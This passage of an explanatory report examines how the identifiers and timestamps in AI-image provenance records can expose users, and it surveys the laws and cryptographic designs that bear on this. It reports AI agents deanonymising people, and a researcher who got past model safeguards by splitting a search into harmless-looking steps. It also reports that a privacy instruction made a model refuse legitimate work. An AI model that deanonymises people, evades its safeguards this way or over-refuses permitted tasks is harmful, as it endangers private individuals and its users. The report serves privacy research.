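The percentages don't carry over directly to AI images, which normally have a creation time but no location. (The World Privacy Forum notes that C2PA metadata can include precise locations, but this matters mostly for cameras.) A picture therefore reveals less than a phone record does. But all three studies depended on a stable label that joined each person's records. Without it, someone who knew about Scott's visit to the bakery would have found only that purchase.

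### Prompts, faces and style

The contents of the pictures can identify someone more directly than their times can. Schneier reports in *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data* that the internet company AOL published three months of web searches by about 658,000 users in 2006. AOL identified each user only by a number, but reporters were able to identify one user without reversing it. *NYT Finds An AOL Searcher* (Battelle, 2006) quotes the New York Times' account of how its reporters traced user 4417749. The user had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, for several people with the surname Arnold, and for homes sold in a housing development. These searches led to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, who confirmed that they were hers. The same number also linked her to searches about her friends' illnesses.

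AOL withdrew the data, but copies stayed online. Prompts embedded in pictures could expose someone similarly. A user might ask for a birthday card for "my nephew Oskar", a logo for a bakery in a named village and a sketch of a loft conversion. Each request might fit hundreds of people, but perhaps only one person fits all three.

An image can reveal part of its prompt even after the prompt field is removed. *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (2025) tests whether software can identify, from a picture alone, which artist the user named in the prompt. Its dataset has 1.95 million images covering 110 artists. Several methods work to some extent, but artists are still hard to identify when the prompt names more than one.

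An artist's name in a prompt does little to identify a user if thousands of others also chose it. Zheng and colleagues found the illustrator Ilya Kuvshinov's name in 208,000 prompts. A user's habitual style may be more identifying. The same study sorted its images into 10,000 groups by style, and someone who keeps returning to an unusual group could be recognisable across accounts. Neither study tried to identify users this way, so it is unclear how well it would work. Style is probably most useful for checking a suspicion raised by other evidence.

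Faces are stronger evidence when a user uploads photographs of themselves or their family. Face-matching software had already improved greatly by 2010. Acquisti, Gross and Stutzman (2014) report in *Face Recognition and Privacy in the Age of Augmented Reality* that in 1997 the best system in a US Defense Department programme missed 54% of true matches when its rate of false matches was one in 1,000. By 2010 the best system missed 0.3%. But recognising a face doesn't establish who made the picture, because the person shown may not have commissioned it, as with the mayor in the caricature.

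### Language models make the search cheaper

The New York Times needed reporters to find Thelma Arnold, and few people would put that much effort into identifying someone over a caricature. AI agents, which are language models that can search the web and use other tools on their own, now do much of this work.

In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) went back to the AOL data. They removed histories in which people had searched for their own names, selected 40 that kept mentioning the same places, jobs or interests, and gave those to an agent with web access. Although the data was about twenty years old, the agent named 10 people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence. This doesn't mean that a quarter of AOL's users are identifiable, because the researchers chose histories that were rich in clues.

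They also repeated a well-known attack on film ratings that Netflix had published without names. Given two of a person's ratings, with some errors added, GPT-5 picked the right record out of 1,000 in 79% of cases. The original attack's specialised method did so in 56% to 60% of cases, depending on its settings, and Claude 4.5 did so in 53%.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried to find the real names of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News. Their agent worked from summaries of each person's posts, with names and direct identifiers removed. It named 226 of them (67%) correctly and 25 incorrectly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. The researchers could check the answers because these users had all linked to their LinkedIn profiles, but such users are probably less careful about privacy than most. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge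 that the success rate would therefore be lower for typical pseudonymous accounts, though they expect the rate of wrong guesses to be closer to what they measured.

Another of their experiments bears more directly on stable labels. They divided Reddit users' film discussions into two sets, as if each person had two accounts, and asked a model to match the pairs. At a confidence threshold where 90% of its answers were right, the model correctly matched 3.1% of the users who had mentioned one film in both sets and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Each extra picture under a label similarly gives a searcher more material for matching.

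AI companies can train or instruct their models to refuse. In a test with small made-up data sets, Ko and colleagues found that a privacy instruction cut the success rates of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 to 7% or less, though it also made Claude refuse a lot of legitimate work. But Tianshi Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, got around existing safeguards by splitting the search into harmless-looking steps. Using widely available tools, Li linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific scientific works. Anthropic had removed identifying details from the interviews before publishing them.

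None of these experiments used AI images, and a caricature contains far less text than a forum history. But a few dozen prompts under one pseudonym would be much closer to what the agents worked with. At a few dollars per attempt, the mayor's office could try to identify every anonymous critic in town.

### What coarser times and fresh identifiers remove

A provider could put only the date in the file. For the imaginary service, this raises the number of requests that fit a single picture from 1,000 to 86.4 million. It also makes matching against posts much less useful to outsiders.

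A coarser time needn't make tracing harder for the provider. If the file contains a random generation identifier, the provider can use it to find the exact log entry, which can keep the time to the second. (Rounding achieves little, however, if a trusted timestamp in the same manifest gives a precise time from moments later.)

Coarser times give much less protection when the label stays the same. In the credit card study, de Montjoye and colleagues widened the dates to 15-day periods, combined the shops into groups of 350 and used only approximate prices. Four purchases then singled out fewer than 15% of people, but ten singled out more than 80%. The decline was similarly slow in the phone study, where the formula implies that making the data ten times coarser reduces the share of people singled out by only about a fifth.

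The imaginary service shows the same pattern. If 8.64 million of its 100 million accounts are active each day, about 480 unrelated accounts will match the dates of five pictures made on different days. With eight pictures, the expected number of unrelated matches falls below one.

If each picture has a fresh random identifier, a stranger can't use the identifier to tell that the pictures came from the same user. The charity poster would then reveal only who posted it, and the times of the five pictures could no longer be combined. Paint's identifier changes with each request. The provider also has to check the rest of the file, since any other value that stays the same for one user, such as a personal signing certificate, would link the pictures again.

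Fresh identifiers don't stop the provider from linking pictures through its log. They also don't help if the designer posts two pictures under the same nickname, or if a single picture contains enough clues to identify the designer. Ko and colleagues gave an agent 30 ChatGPT conversations. Names, email addresses and file paths were masked, and no identifier showed which conversations came from the same user. The agent still named one person correctly by combining an employer, a research topic, a rough location and the dates of events in that person's career.

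## What the law requires, allows and forbids in the record

California, China and India require AI images to carry a unique identifier, but none of their laws requires the file to name the user. Giving every picture a fresh identifier meets California's requirement and also protects users from strangers. The laws differ on what a provider may show to people who check an image and what it must keep on its server. In the EU, the treatment of a hashed user identifier depends mainly on data protection law and can change depending on who holds the hash.

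### California's required fields

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) became operative on 2 August 2026, seven months later than first planned. On 30 September, the state rewrote much of it through SB 1000, which took effect immediately. CalMatters (2026) publishes the new text.

Both versions require a hidden disclosure in AI images, video and audio. It must give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date of creation or alteration, and "a unique identifier". SB 1000 also requires it to show whether the system created or altered the content. The provider can put these details in the file or on a permanent website that the file links to, so a watermark with room for only a short code could still comply.

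The original Act covered systems with more than a million monthly users. SB 1000 covers any generative AI system that the public can use in California. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a year of noncompliance comes to about $1.8 million.

Two of these rules limit how far a provider can protect users' privacy. Recording only the date would make users harder to pick out, but the law also requires a time. It doesn't set the precision, so rounding to the hour might be enough. The disclosure must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", as far as technically feasible. Ordinary metadata clearly isn't, so providers have a reason to use watermarks, and an identifier in a watermark will survive in many more copies of the image than one in metadata.

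### Whether the identifier is itself personal

The 2024 Act divided provenance data into two kinds. "System provenance data" described the type of system used or the content's authenticity, and was "not reasonably capable of being associated with a particular user". "Personal provenance data" contained either personal information or unique device, system or service information that was reasonably capable of being associated with a particular user. Each provider had to offer a free detection tool that displayed system provenance data and withheld personal provenance data.

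The required identifier could fit either definition, because the Act didn't specify whose ability to link it to a user counts. Suppose the flood picture contains a random generation identifier, and the provider's log lists it beside the designer's account. The identifier is unique information from a service, and the provider can easily link it to a user, so it looks like personal provenance data. It looks like system provenance data if the test is whether a stranger could make that link.

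These rules fit together awkwardly, but they don't contradict each other. The Act restricted what the detection tool could output and retain, but never forbade a provider to embed personal provenance data. A provider could therefore obey every rule by embedding the identifier and hiding it from people who used the tool. It seems odd that legislators would make a field compulsory and then have the tool conceal it, which suggests they thought of the identifier as system data, but the Act's wording doesn't settle whether it is.

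Whether the identifier was personal provenance data probably depended on how the provider designed it. The Act required no log, so a random number that nobody stored beside an account would have satisfied the wording and couldn't have been associated with a user, but it would also have been useless for tracing. A hash of the designer's email address would plainly have been personal provenance data. A provider might still have argued that such a hash qualified as the identifier, because the Act didn't state whether the identifier had to be unique to an image, a request or a user.

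SB 1000 drops the term "personal provenance data" and instead requires the tool to withhold "personal information", as the California Consumer Privacy Act defines it. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Digital content provenance* (2024), that definition covers anything that "could reasonably be linked, directly or indirectly" with a particular consumer or household. Its examples include account names, online identifiers and unique personal identifiers.

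The privacy act also defines a unique personal identifier as a persistent identifier that can be used to recognise a consumer, family or device over time and across different services, and it gives a "unique pseudonym" as one example. A hash that stays the same in all the designer's pictures fits this definition well. A fresh random number doesn't fit because it isn't persistent, although it could still come under the general wording about indirect links if the provider logs it.

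California's AI law makes a "unique identifier" a compulsory field, but it does not require a persistent label for each user. A provider might think it does because the privacy act treats "unique identifier" and "unique personal identifier" as the same thing. The AI law borrows only the privacy act's definition of personal information.

SB 1000 also removed an exception for digital signatures. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis of the bill, *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), shows that the law then excluded "information contained within a digital signature" from personal provenance data. A detection tool could therefore have displayed a user's name if it was in the signing certificate. Under SB 1000, the tool must treat a name in a signature like a name anywhere else.

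### What California's checking tool may show and keep

The tool, now called a disclosure verification tool, may output personal information only if the person it concerns has expressly agreed to include it in the content. The provider must first warn that person that the information will become part of the file's permanent digital footprint and that nobody can retract it from copies already in circulation.

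However, the restriction applies to the provider's tool, not to the file. If a provider put a hashed email address in the manifest, its own tool would have to withhold the hash, but any independent program that reads C2PA manifests could display it, and the mayor's office would use one of those. The consent clause suggests that legislators expected a file to contain personal information only if the user chose to add it, but the law does not directly ban embedding it without consent.

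The rules on retention are stricter. A provider may not collect, use, retain or share personal information from the tool's users, or from content they submit, beyond what is strictly necessary to comply with the law. If the mayor's office uploads the caricature to the tool, the provider can't use that upload to find out who made the caricature, and would need to receive the picture another way.

Another clause could matter much more for tracing. It bars a provider from requiring personal information to use its AI system, unless the provider strictly needs that information to comply with the AI law itself. That law doesn't require the provider to know who its users are. Read literally, the clause would therefore stop an image provider from requiring an email address, and without account details the provider couldn't trace an image to an account. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency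 Requirements* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the clause without discussing this consequence. A court may well read the clause more narrowly, since a company that charges for images needs to bill its users, but the wording contains no exception for billing or preventing abuse.

TechInformed reports that large online platforms, including social networks, face additional duties from 1 January 2027. Under the 2025 amendment that created those duties, platforms must detect provenance data that follows widely adopted standards, and they may not knowingly strip system provenance data where keeping it is technically feasible. They have no such duty to preserve personal information. A platform will therefore also have to decide whether an identifier is system provenance data or personal information before removing it.

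Separating personal from system provenance data may be impossible in a signed manifest, because deleting one field breaks the signature. A California bill from 2024, AB 1791, would have required platforms to delete the personal data and keep the system data. If a platform couldn't delete one without the other, it would have had to delete both, show the system data in a label on the post, and put that data back into the file when someone downloaded it. The downloaded file would have had neither the user's identity nor the original signature.

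### Article 50 and the EU's code of practice

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated images in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as artificial. Providers' methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The article doesn't list any fields or refer to the user's identity.

The details are in the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which Bontcheva, Bechmann and other independent experts drafted for the European Commission and finished in June 2026. In the code, "will" marks measures that are mandatory for companies that sign, while "encouraged" and "may" mark voluntary ones. Signing is voluntary, and following the code is not conclusive evidence that a company complies with the Act.

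For images that can circulate online, signatories to the code will normally use both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. The metadata must record whether AI generated or manipulated the content, and include a signature and, where the system knows the time, a timestamp. The code encourages signatories to add the names of the system and the company, the time of generation and the type of any edits. They may also add the model's identifier and version number.

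The California Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) quotes the chairs of the group that wrote these rules as calling them aligned with California's. The general approach is aligned, but an image with only the metadata the code requires would lack the provider's name, the system version and the unique identifier that California requires. A company that serves both markets will probably find it easier to include everything on California's longer list in every file.

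Logging is optional, and signatories can't rely on it alone. If they log or fingerprint images as a marking measure, they have to limit it to the output and give users control over what is logged, how it is stored and how long it is kept. Bontcheva and colleagues add that the measure creates no general commitment to "log, monitor, or retain prompts". Such a log is for checking whether a system made an image, which doesn't require an account number. The limits seem to apply only to logs kept for marking, so a provider could still keep a separate log for investigating abuse, subject to data protection law.

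The code's detection rules resemble California's in how they treat content that people submit for checking. A signatory must delete the content as soon as the check is finished, and may process it only to detect the markings, apart from a few purposes such as security. But California's tool must withhold a hashed user identifier if it counts as personal information, whereas under the European code, where the metadata or watermark contains additional information, signatories "will incorporate such information into the detection results". Taken alone, the European rule would require the detector to display the identifier, and only the general duty to follow data protection law supports withholding it.

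### WITNESS's objection to the second draft

The final code added privacy wording that was not in the second draft, which the European Commission (2026) published in March. That draft required signed metadata to include "an interoperable identifier" that a watermark or fingerprint could refer to, along with directions to the provider's detection tool. It also called for a second watermark, readable by the public, containing an identifier for the metadata. The draft's measure on metadata set no limit on personal information.

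WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works on video and technology, objected that the draft code mentioned privacy in its measures on watermarks and logs but not in the measure on metadata, which most providers would use. It didn't think the EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), was enough to fill the gap, because people disagree about what counts as personal data in signed metadata and companies would reach different answers. It also expected countries without an equivalent of the GDPR to copy the code without filling the gap.

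WITNESS proposed three changes to the code that affect the record. Metadata should contain no personally identifiable information by default, unless it is strictly necessary or the user has chosen to include it. Signatories should be free to remove personal information from existing metadata when the person concerned asks, or when the record doesn't need it. The code should also separate system provenance from personal provenance, making system provenance mandatory and protecting personal provenance by default.

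The code's final text adopts much of the first proposal. It encourages richer metadata "without including privacy-sensitive or business-sensitive information". It makes exceptions for information that is strictly necessary or that the user asks for, nearly the same ones WITNESS suggested. Such information must comply with data protection law, and the code encourages signatories to put it in a separate part of the metadata.

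The final obligation is weaker than the one WITNESS wrote, though, which said that signatories "shall ensure" that metadata leaves out personally identifiable information by default. In the final version, the wording on privacy-sensitive information is in a sentence about what signatories are "encouraged" to do, which makes it voluntary under the code's own definitions. The mandatory part only repeats that data protection law applies. The sub-measure also doesn't specify whether a hashed user identifier is privacy-sensitive, and WITNESS was worried about this sort of disagreement.

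WITNESS didn't get the redaction exception it asked for. Signatories must still keep existing metadata markings where they can, though the final text allows changes for "specific legitimate processing", such as security audits and research. Removing a name at someone's request might qualify, and a voluntary code can't override a person's legal right to erasure. But a cautious company would have to work that out for itself.

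The drafters didn't adopt the third proposal. Most system provenance is still optional, and the final code has no separate category for personal provenance. (WITNESS had argued that lawmakers elsewhere were already drawing this line. California, the obvious example, then deleted the personal half of it.)

The final drafters also removed the requirement for an interoperable identifier from the measure on metadata, which helps privacy. But they cut the only sentence about protecting users from the measure on watermarks. It had asked for watermarks that could be detected in a fragment of the content, so that people needn't upload all of it. As a result, the code's advice against privacy-sensitive information covers the manifest but not the watermark. A provider that hid a fixed string for each user in the pixels would be subject to the GDPR, but it wouldn't be going against that advice.

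### China's numbered files and six-month logs

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a compulsory national standard, GB 45438-2025. Providers must put a visible label on many kinds of AI content and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The measures also encourage watermarks.

The standard defines the hidden label as a block of metadata called "AIGC" with seven fields. One gives the content's status as 1 (AI-generated), 2 (possibly AI-generated) or 3 (suspected). Two hold the producer's name or code and a number that the producer assigns to the content. In two more, the platform that distributes the picture adds its own name or code and a second number. The companies can use the two remaining reserved fields for security information, such as a check that nobody has altered the label.

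None of the seven fields is meant to identify the user. But the producer's number can identify the generation and the platform's number can identify the upload, so the flood picture could be traced to entries in two companies' logs. China's earlier rules on synthetic media also require services to verify the real identities of users who publish content. If both companies log the numbers beside accounts, either number could lead to a verified person, which is rarely possible with an American image service.

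The measures directly require logs in one situation, when a provider gives a user an image without the visible label at the user's request. The provider may do this once its user agreement makes clear that the user is now responsible for labelling. The hidden label stays in the file. The provider must then keep logs, including information about who received the content, for at least six months. By comparison, OpenAI keeps its API abuse logs for up to 30 days by default.

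### India's identifiers and its warning to users

India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026. A service that lets people create synthetic images must label them and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata or another provenance mechanism that includes a unique identifier. The identifier's stated purpose is to identify the intermediary's computer resource, meaning the service that made the image. The service may not let anyone remove or suppress the identifier.

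The rules separately require a service to warn users that if they break the rules on synthetic content, it may identify them and disclose their identity to a complainant who is a victim or is acting for one. Any disclosure must be "in accordance with applicable law", so the power to disclose seems to come from other law, with this clause only requiring notice of it. Of the four marking regimes, this is the only one that requires services to tell users that a private person might learn their identity.

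| | Identifier in the file | User's identity | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Required | Checking tool withholds it without consent | Not required by the AI law |
| EU code | Dropped from the metadata measure | Discouraged in metadata unless necessary or requested | Optional, limited to the output |
| China | Content number required | No field for it | At least six months if the visible label is omitted |
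| India | Required where feasible, to identify the service | Possible disclosure to a victim | Registration details kept for 180 days after an account closes |

A provider can comply with all four regimes by giving each picture a random identifier. None of them gives the provider a reason to embed a hashed user identifier.

### When a hash is personal data in Europe

A provider might embed a hashed user identifier for its own investigations. If the hash is personal data under the GDPR, the provider needs a legal basis for using it, must tell users about it and must limit it to what is necessary. Personal data is information relating to a person whom someone can identify, directly or indirectly. Under the GDPR's preamble, whether a person is identifiable depends on the means that the holder of the data or someone else is "reasonably likely" to use, given their cost, the time they take and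 the available technology.

The staff of the US Federal Trade Commission warn without qualification that hashes aren't anonymous. Under European law, whether coded data is anonymous now depends more on who holds it, following the Court of Justice's judgment in *EDPS v SRB* of 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had invited former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to comment on its decisions. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Each comment had a random code, and only the SRB could link the codes to people, using its database. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that the SRB should have told the commenters that Deloitte would receive their data.

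The court held that pseudonymised data isn't always personal data for everyone who holds it. It may not be personal data for a recipient such as Deloitte if the recipient can't undo the pseudonymisation and can't identify people by other means, such as cross-checking with other information. The comments remained personal data for the SRB, which had the database. The SRB's duty to inform people arose when it collected the comments, so the court judged identifiability from the SRB's position at that time, regardless of whether Deloitte could identify anyone.

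(The case arose under the regulation that covers EU institutions, but its definition of personal data is the same as the GDPR's.)

The SRB's codes were much more like generation identifiers than hashed user identifiers. They were random, so Deloitte couldn't use them to test a guess about who had written a comment. If the SRB had used plain hashes of email addresses, anyone at Deloitte with a list of addresses could have tested such guesses, and the court's second condition would probably not have been met. A provider therefore can't assume that the judgment protects the recipients of an ordinary hash.

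The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, had taken a stricter position in its January 2025 consultation draft of guidelines on pseudonymisation. Under that draft, pseudonymised data remains personal even when one organisation has the data and another has the key or table needed to decode it, as long as someone is reasonably likely to combine them. In its judgment eight months later, the court put more weight on what each holder can do. The EDPB issued draft guidelines on anonymisation in July 2026. EDPB guidelines indicate to companies how regulators are likely to act, but they don't bind the court.

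### One token, three holders

The court's test gives different results for the same picture. Suppose a stranger has uploaded the caricature of the mayor, with a token in it, to a social network. The table shows whether the token is likely to be personal data about the designer.

| Token in the picture | For the provider | For the social network | For a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain hash of an email address | Yes | Yes, if it can obtain the address | Yes, with a suitable list of addresses |
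| Keyed hash, the same in every picture | Yes | Yes, if another picture links it to a name | Yes, if another picture links it to a name |
| Random identifier, new for each picture | Yes, while the log lasts | Usually no | Usually no |

The provider can identify the designer using its customer list, key or log. A random identifier may stop being personal data for the provider once it has deleted the log entry and every backup, provided that nothing else it holds links the picture to the designer. A plain hash always remains personal data for the provider, because anyone, including the provider, can recompute it from the address.

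The social network can match the plain hash to a person nearly as easily, by hashing its own users' email addresses. It need not have done so, because the legal question is whether it is reasonably likely to have the means. The keyed hash prevents this calculation. But if the designer has also posted the charity poster under their real name, the network can connect that name to the other file through the token both files share, which is the kind of cross-checking the court described.

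The random identifier reveals nothing to the network unless the image provider helps. In *Breyer* (2016), the Court of Justice decided that visitors' internet addresses were personal data for a website's operator because it had legal means of getting the visitors identified with the internet provider's help. A network with a contract that lets it ask the image provider who made a picture would probably be in the same position, but one that can only ask and expect a refusal would not.

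*Breyer* also excludes means of identification that the law prohibits or that would take disproportionate effort. A stranger who searches for a hash in a list of stolen email addresses may be breaking the law, so a lawyer could argue that the hash isn't personal data for that stranger, even though the search could still identify the designer. The argument fails for the mayor's office, which needs only the published addresses of 40 local artists.

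If the designer uploads the picture from their own account, the network's record of the upload is personal data about them regardless of the token. The token matters when somebody else posts the picture, or when the designer posts it under a name the network can't connect to them.

To avoid the SRB's mistake, a provider that plans to send tokens to a checking service or a network should tell its users so when it collects their data, even if the recipient won't be able to identify anyone. It is less clear how this applies when users download the files and post them themselves, because the provider then sends nothing directly to the network.

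### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, information would not be personal for an organisation that can't identify the person by means that organisation is reasonably likely to use. This resembles *EDPS v SRB*, but the proposal goes further by adding that the information would not become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person.

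Current case law differs from the Commission's wording. The Court of Justice has held that when an organisation makes data available to someone who can identify the person, the data is personal for the recipient and, indirectly, for the organisation. For example, a small art forum might keep no email addresses and show the caricature, with its plain hash, to anyone who visits. The forum can't identify the designer, but a data broker that downloads the file can. Under the existing rule, the forum is probably handling personal data if a broker is reasonably likely to download the file. Under the Commission's wording, it probably isn't, and the GDPR would not require it to remove the hash.

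The change would barely affect the image provider, which can identify its own users under either definition. It would mainly free the companies between the provider and the public, which decide whether a token stays in the file.

The EDPB and the EDPS urged legislators in February 2026 to reject the new definition, arguing that it would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, settled its position on the package in October 2026. Until the Council and the European Parliament agree on a text, the existing definition applies, and the forum should treat the hash as the designer's personal data.

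## Record designs that limit who can identify the user

A random identifier satisfies the marking laws, but the provider can use it to trace an image only while its log lasts. *CLaW* (2026) instead gives each user a fixed watermark, an approach that the survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) also describes. This avoids the problem but makes the user's pictures linkable to one another.

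Six better designs follow, from the simplest to the most protective. All of them assume that the provider keeps no other record of who made which image. If it keeps one, a thief can steal it or a court can demand it, however careful the cryptography in the file is.

### A random identifier and a log that expires

1. For each image, the server generates a random 128-bit number and embeds it.
2. It stores the number beside the account in a log, and deletes the entry after a fixed period, such as 90 days.
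3. To trace an image, the provider looks up the number.

Paint's identifier works like the first step. The number isn't calculated from anything about the user, so no future advance in code-breaking can recover a name from it. The provider can also delete one user's entries, and any backups of them, while keeping everyone else's.

A service that makes ten billion images a year and keeps a 32-byte entry for each one for 90 days needs about 79 gigabytes, which costs little to store. A thief could copy the whole log onto a memory stick, but would get only 90 days of entries.

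### A keyed hash with keys that expire

1. The server combines a secret key with the account number and the image's number in that account's sequence (1, 2, 3 and so on), and embeds the resulting keyed hash.
2. It stores the key and a count of each account's images. Every month it starts the counts again with a new key, and it deletes each key after a year.
3. To trace an image, the provider recomputes the hash for every account and image number until one matches.

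This is the guessing attack on plain hashes, except that only the key holder can carry it out. If 100 million accounts each made 72 images in a month, the provider would have 7.2 billion hashes to try. One RTX 5090 would need about a second at its benchmark speed, assuming a keyed hash takes four times as long as a plain one.

The provider could leave out the image number and hash only the account and the month. The designer's pictures would then all carry the same label in July and a different one in August, so anyone could link pictures from the same month but not from different months.

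A third option is to hash the original image with the key. *Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!* (2026) finds that using a separate message for each image prevents linking but not forgery, and that checking a message made from the original image requires that image as well as the marked copy. Using an image number instead avoids the need for the original, which the provider may not have kept.

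Deleting a monthly key works only if the keys are independent random values, because a provider that derives them from one master key can recreate any key it has deleted. The account number should also be random. If the provider used an email address instead, anyone with the key could compute the same hash again after the account is gone.

### An encrypted account number

1. The server joins the account number to some fresh random bits, encrypts the result with a secret key and embeds it.
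2. It stores only the key and its usual customer list.
3. To trace an image, the provider decrypts the embedded value and looks up the account.

A 128-bit value can hold a 32-bit account number, 64 random bits and 32 zeros, and the standard cipher AES can encrypt it as a single block. The random bits make each image's encrypted value different. The zeros act as a check, because bits decoded from an unmarked photograph would decrypt to 32 zeros in the right place only about once in 4.3 billion tries. One wrong bit in the encrypted value scrambles the whole decrypted block, so the watermark also needs error correction.

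The provider can trace a picture ten years later without a log of images or a search. This is also the main weakness, because anyone who steals the key can link every picture made with it, however old, and can name the users with the customer list.

With AES, the server that marks the images has to hold this key all the time. Public-key encryption uses one key to encrypt and another to decrypt, so the provider can keep the decryption key offline. But anyone who obtains the encryption key can produce a valid-looking value for the designer's account, so the provider should also sign the value. A manifest could hold the encrypted value today, because C2PA's implementation guidance lets companies add encrypted assertions under their own labels.

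As with a fixed watermark, an innocent user whose embedded value turns up in a fake has no logged prompt to point to.

### An encrypted account number with a split key

1. Five organisations jointly create a public encryption key. Each holds one share of the matching decryption key.
2. The provider encrypts the account number with the public key, afresh for each image, then signs and embeds the result.
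3. To trace an image, at least three of the five apply their shares to the encrypted value. Their combined results reveal the account number.
4. The provider looks up the account.

The usual way to split a key is Shamir's secret sharing, which hides the secret *s* in a curve:

$$f(x) = s + ax + bx^2 \pmod p$$

The numbers *a* and *b* are random, *p* is a prime, and "mod *p*" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by *p*. The five organisations receive one value each, from *f*(1) to *f*(5). Three points determine a curve of this kind, but two leave every value of *s* equally possible.

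For example, if *s* = 7, *a* = 3, *b* = 5 and *p* = 17, the shares are 15, 16, 10, 14 and 11. The first three holders can recover the secret with fixed weights: 3 × 15 − 3 × 16 + 10 = 7. For a real key, the prime is about 77 digits long.

The holders don't have to put the key together to use it. In elliptic-curve encryption, everyone knows a starting point *G*, and the public key is *P* = *sG*. For each image the provider picks a random number *r*, embeds *rG*, and encrypts the account number with a key derived from *rP*. Each holder multiplies *rG* by its own share, and the same weights as before give

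$$3f(1)\,rG - 3f(2)\,rG + f(3)\,rG = s\,rG = rP$$

This unlocks one image. Nobody learns *s*, so the three holders can't use the result to open another.

If each organisation has an independent 5% chance of losing its share of the key to a thief, the chance that at least three of the five do is about 0.12%. If each is out of action 5% of the time, the chance that too few are available to trace an image is also about 0.12%. In practice, thefts and outages are less independent than this, particularly if all five organisations run the same software. The organisations should also create the key jointly, because anyone who created it alone and handed out the shares could keep a copy.

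The embedded value takes at least 320 bits, with 256 for *rG* and 64 for the encrypted account number with a check. That is more than InvisMark's 256 bits, so the value would have to go in the manifest or in a repository that the watermark points to. A large quantum computer could break elliptic-curve encryption and expose the account numbers in pictures already in circulation. Encryption designed to resist such an attack takes thousands of bits.

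### The flood picture under three designs

Suppose the designer, who has account 4471, makes the flood picture on 27 July, and it is the account's twelfth image that month.

| | Random identifier, 30-day log | Keyed hash, keys kept for a year | Encrypted number, split key |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the file | A random number | Keyed hash of "4471" and "12" | "4471", encrypted with a fresh random value |
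| On the server | The number and the account, until 26 August | July's key and the account's image count | No record of the image |
| Traceable on day 10 | Yes | Yes | If three holders agree |
| Traceable on day 40 | No | Yes | If three holders agree |
| Traceable on day 400 | No | No | If three holders agree |

The caricature, made two days later, carries an unrelated value in each case, so a stranger who compares the two files learns nothing from the identifiers.

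On day 10, a dishonest employee of the provider could find the designer's name without help, either in the log or by using July's key. With a split key, the employee would need help from three other organisations. But the split key never expires by itself, so the designer would still be traceable in ten years. The organisations could prevent this by creating a new key each month and destroying their shares of the old ones after a year.

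### Group signatures

1. An issuer registers each user and gives the user's software a private signing key.
2. The software signs a hash of each image, and the signature goes into the manifest.
3. Anyone can check with a single public key that some registered user signed the image.
4. A named authority with a separate opening key can find out which user it was.

David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced group signatures in 1991. By the usual informal definition, a group signature is anonymous if only the group manager can feasibly identify the signer. *Foundations of Group Signatures* criticises this definition for not specifying what an attacker can do, such as see or request earlier signatures. This matters for images because anyone can collect hundreds of them from public websites, and the signatures must stay anonymous even then.

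Group signatures can protect the designer from a false accusation by the provider. With the designs above, the provider could embed the designer's account number in any picture. In a group signature scheme where each user's software chooses its own secret, nobody else can sign in that user's name, including the group manager. Someone who stole the designer's password would also need the signing key to do so.

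This protection disappears if the provider's server holds all the signing keys, which would be the easiest way to add group signatures to a website. The signature would then be no stronger as evidence than a statement from the provider, and an encrypted account number would serve the same purpose with far fewer bits.

One compact group signature scheme needs about 2,700 bits per signature on a modern elliptic curve, which is much too long for an image watermark. In a variant called message-dependent opening, the authority can identify a signer only after a second authority releases a token for that message. One version of this variant needs about 3,630 bits per signature, down from 75,820 in an earlier scheme.

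### Anonymous credentials

1. An issuer checks that a person may use the service, perhaps because they have paid, and signs a credential for them. The credential includes a secret number that the issuer never sees.
2. For each image, the user's software produces a fresh proof that it holds a valid credential, tied to the image's hash.
3. The proof goes into the manifest. Nobody stores a link between the proof and a name.
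4. Anyone can check the proof, and nobody can trace it to the user.

The proof is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A leading method is BBS, which the internet standards body IETF is working to standardise. The IETF draft *The BBS Signature Scheme* (2024) describes how an issuer can sign several facts at once and the holder can then choose which to disclose in each proof. Two proofs from the same credential don't reveal that they share a source. Kalos's draft on blind BBS signatures describes how to include the secret number without making the signature longer.

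The credential has to replace the login. If the designer signs in with an email address and then attaches an anonymous proof, the provider still knows who asked for the picture. Network addresses and card payments can also identify the designer.

Full anonymity makes it hard to ban anyone. *BBS per Verifier Linkability* (Kalos and Bernstein, 2025) describes a variant of BBS signatures for services that need to recognise a returning user. An image provider could use it to block an abusive user without learning that user's name. The provider should keep the pseudonym on its server, because a pseudonym in the file would again link the user's pictures to each other.

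With anonymous credentials, someone harmed by a fake image could never get the user's name from the provider. They are therefore a poor fit for a service that promises to help victims, but they suit a service whose users have more to fear from being identified.

### The six designs compared

The sizes leave out error correction, and the keyed hash is the version with an image number.

| Design | Who can link images | Who can name the user | What a stolen key or a court order exposes | Does deletion work? | Cost per image |
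|---|---|---|---|---|---|
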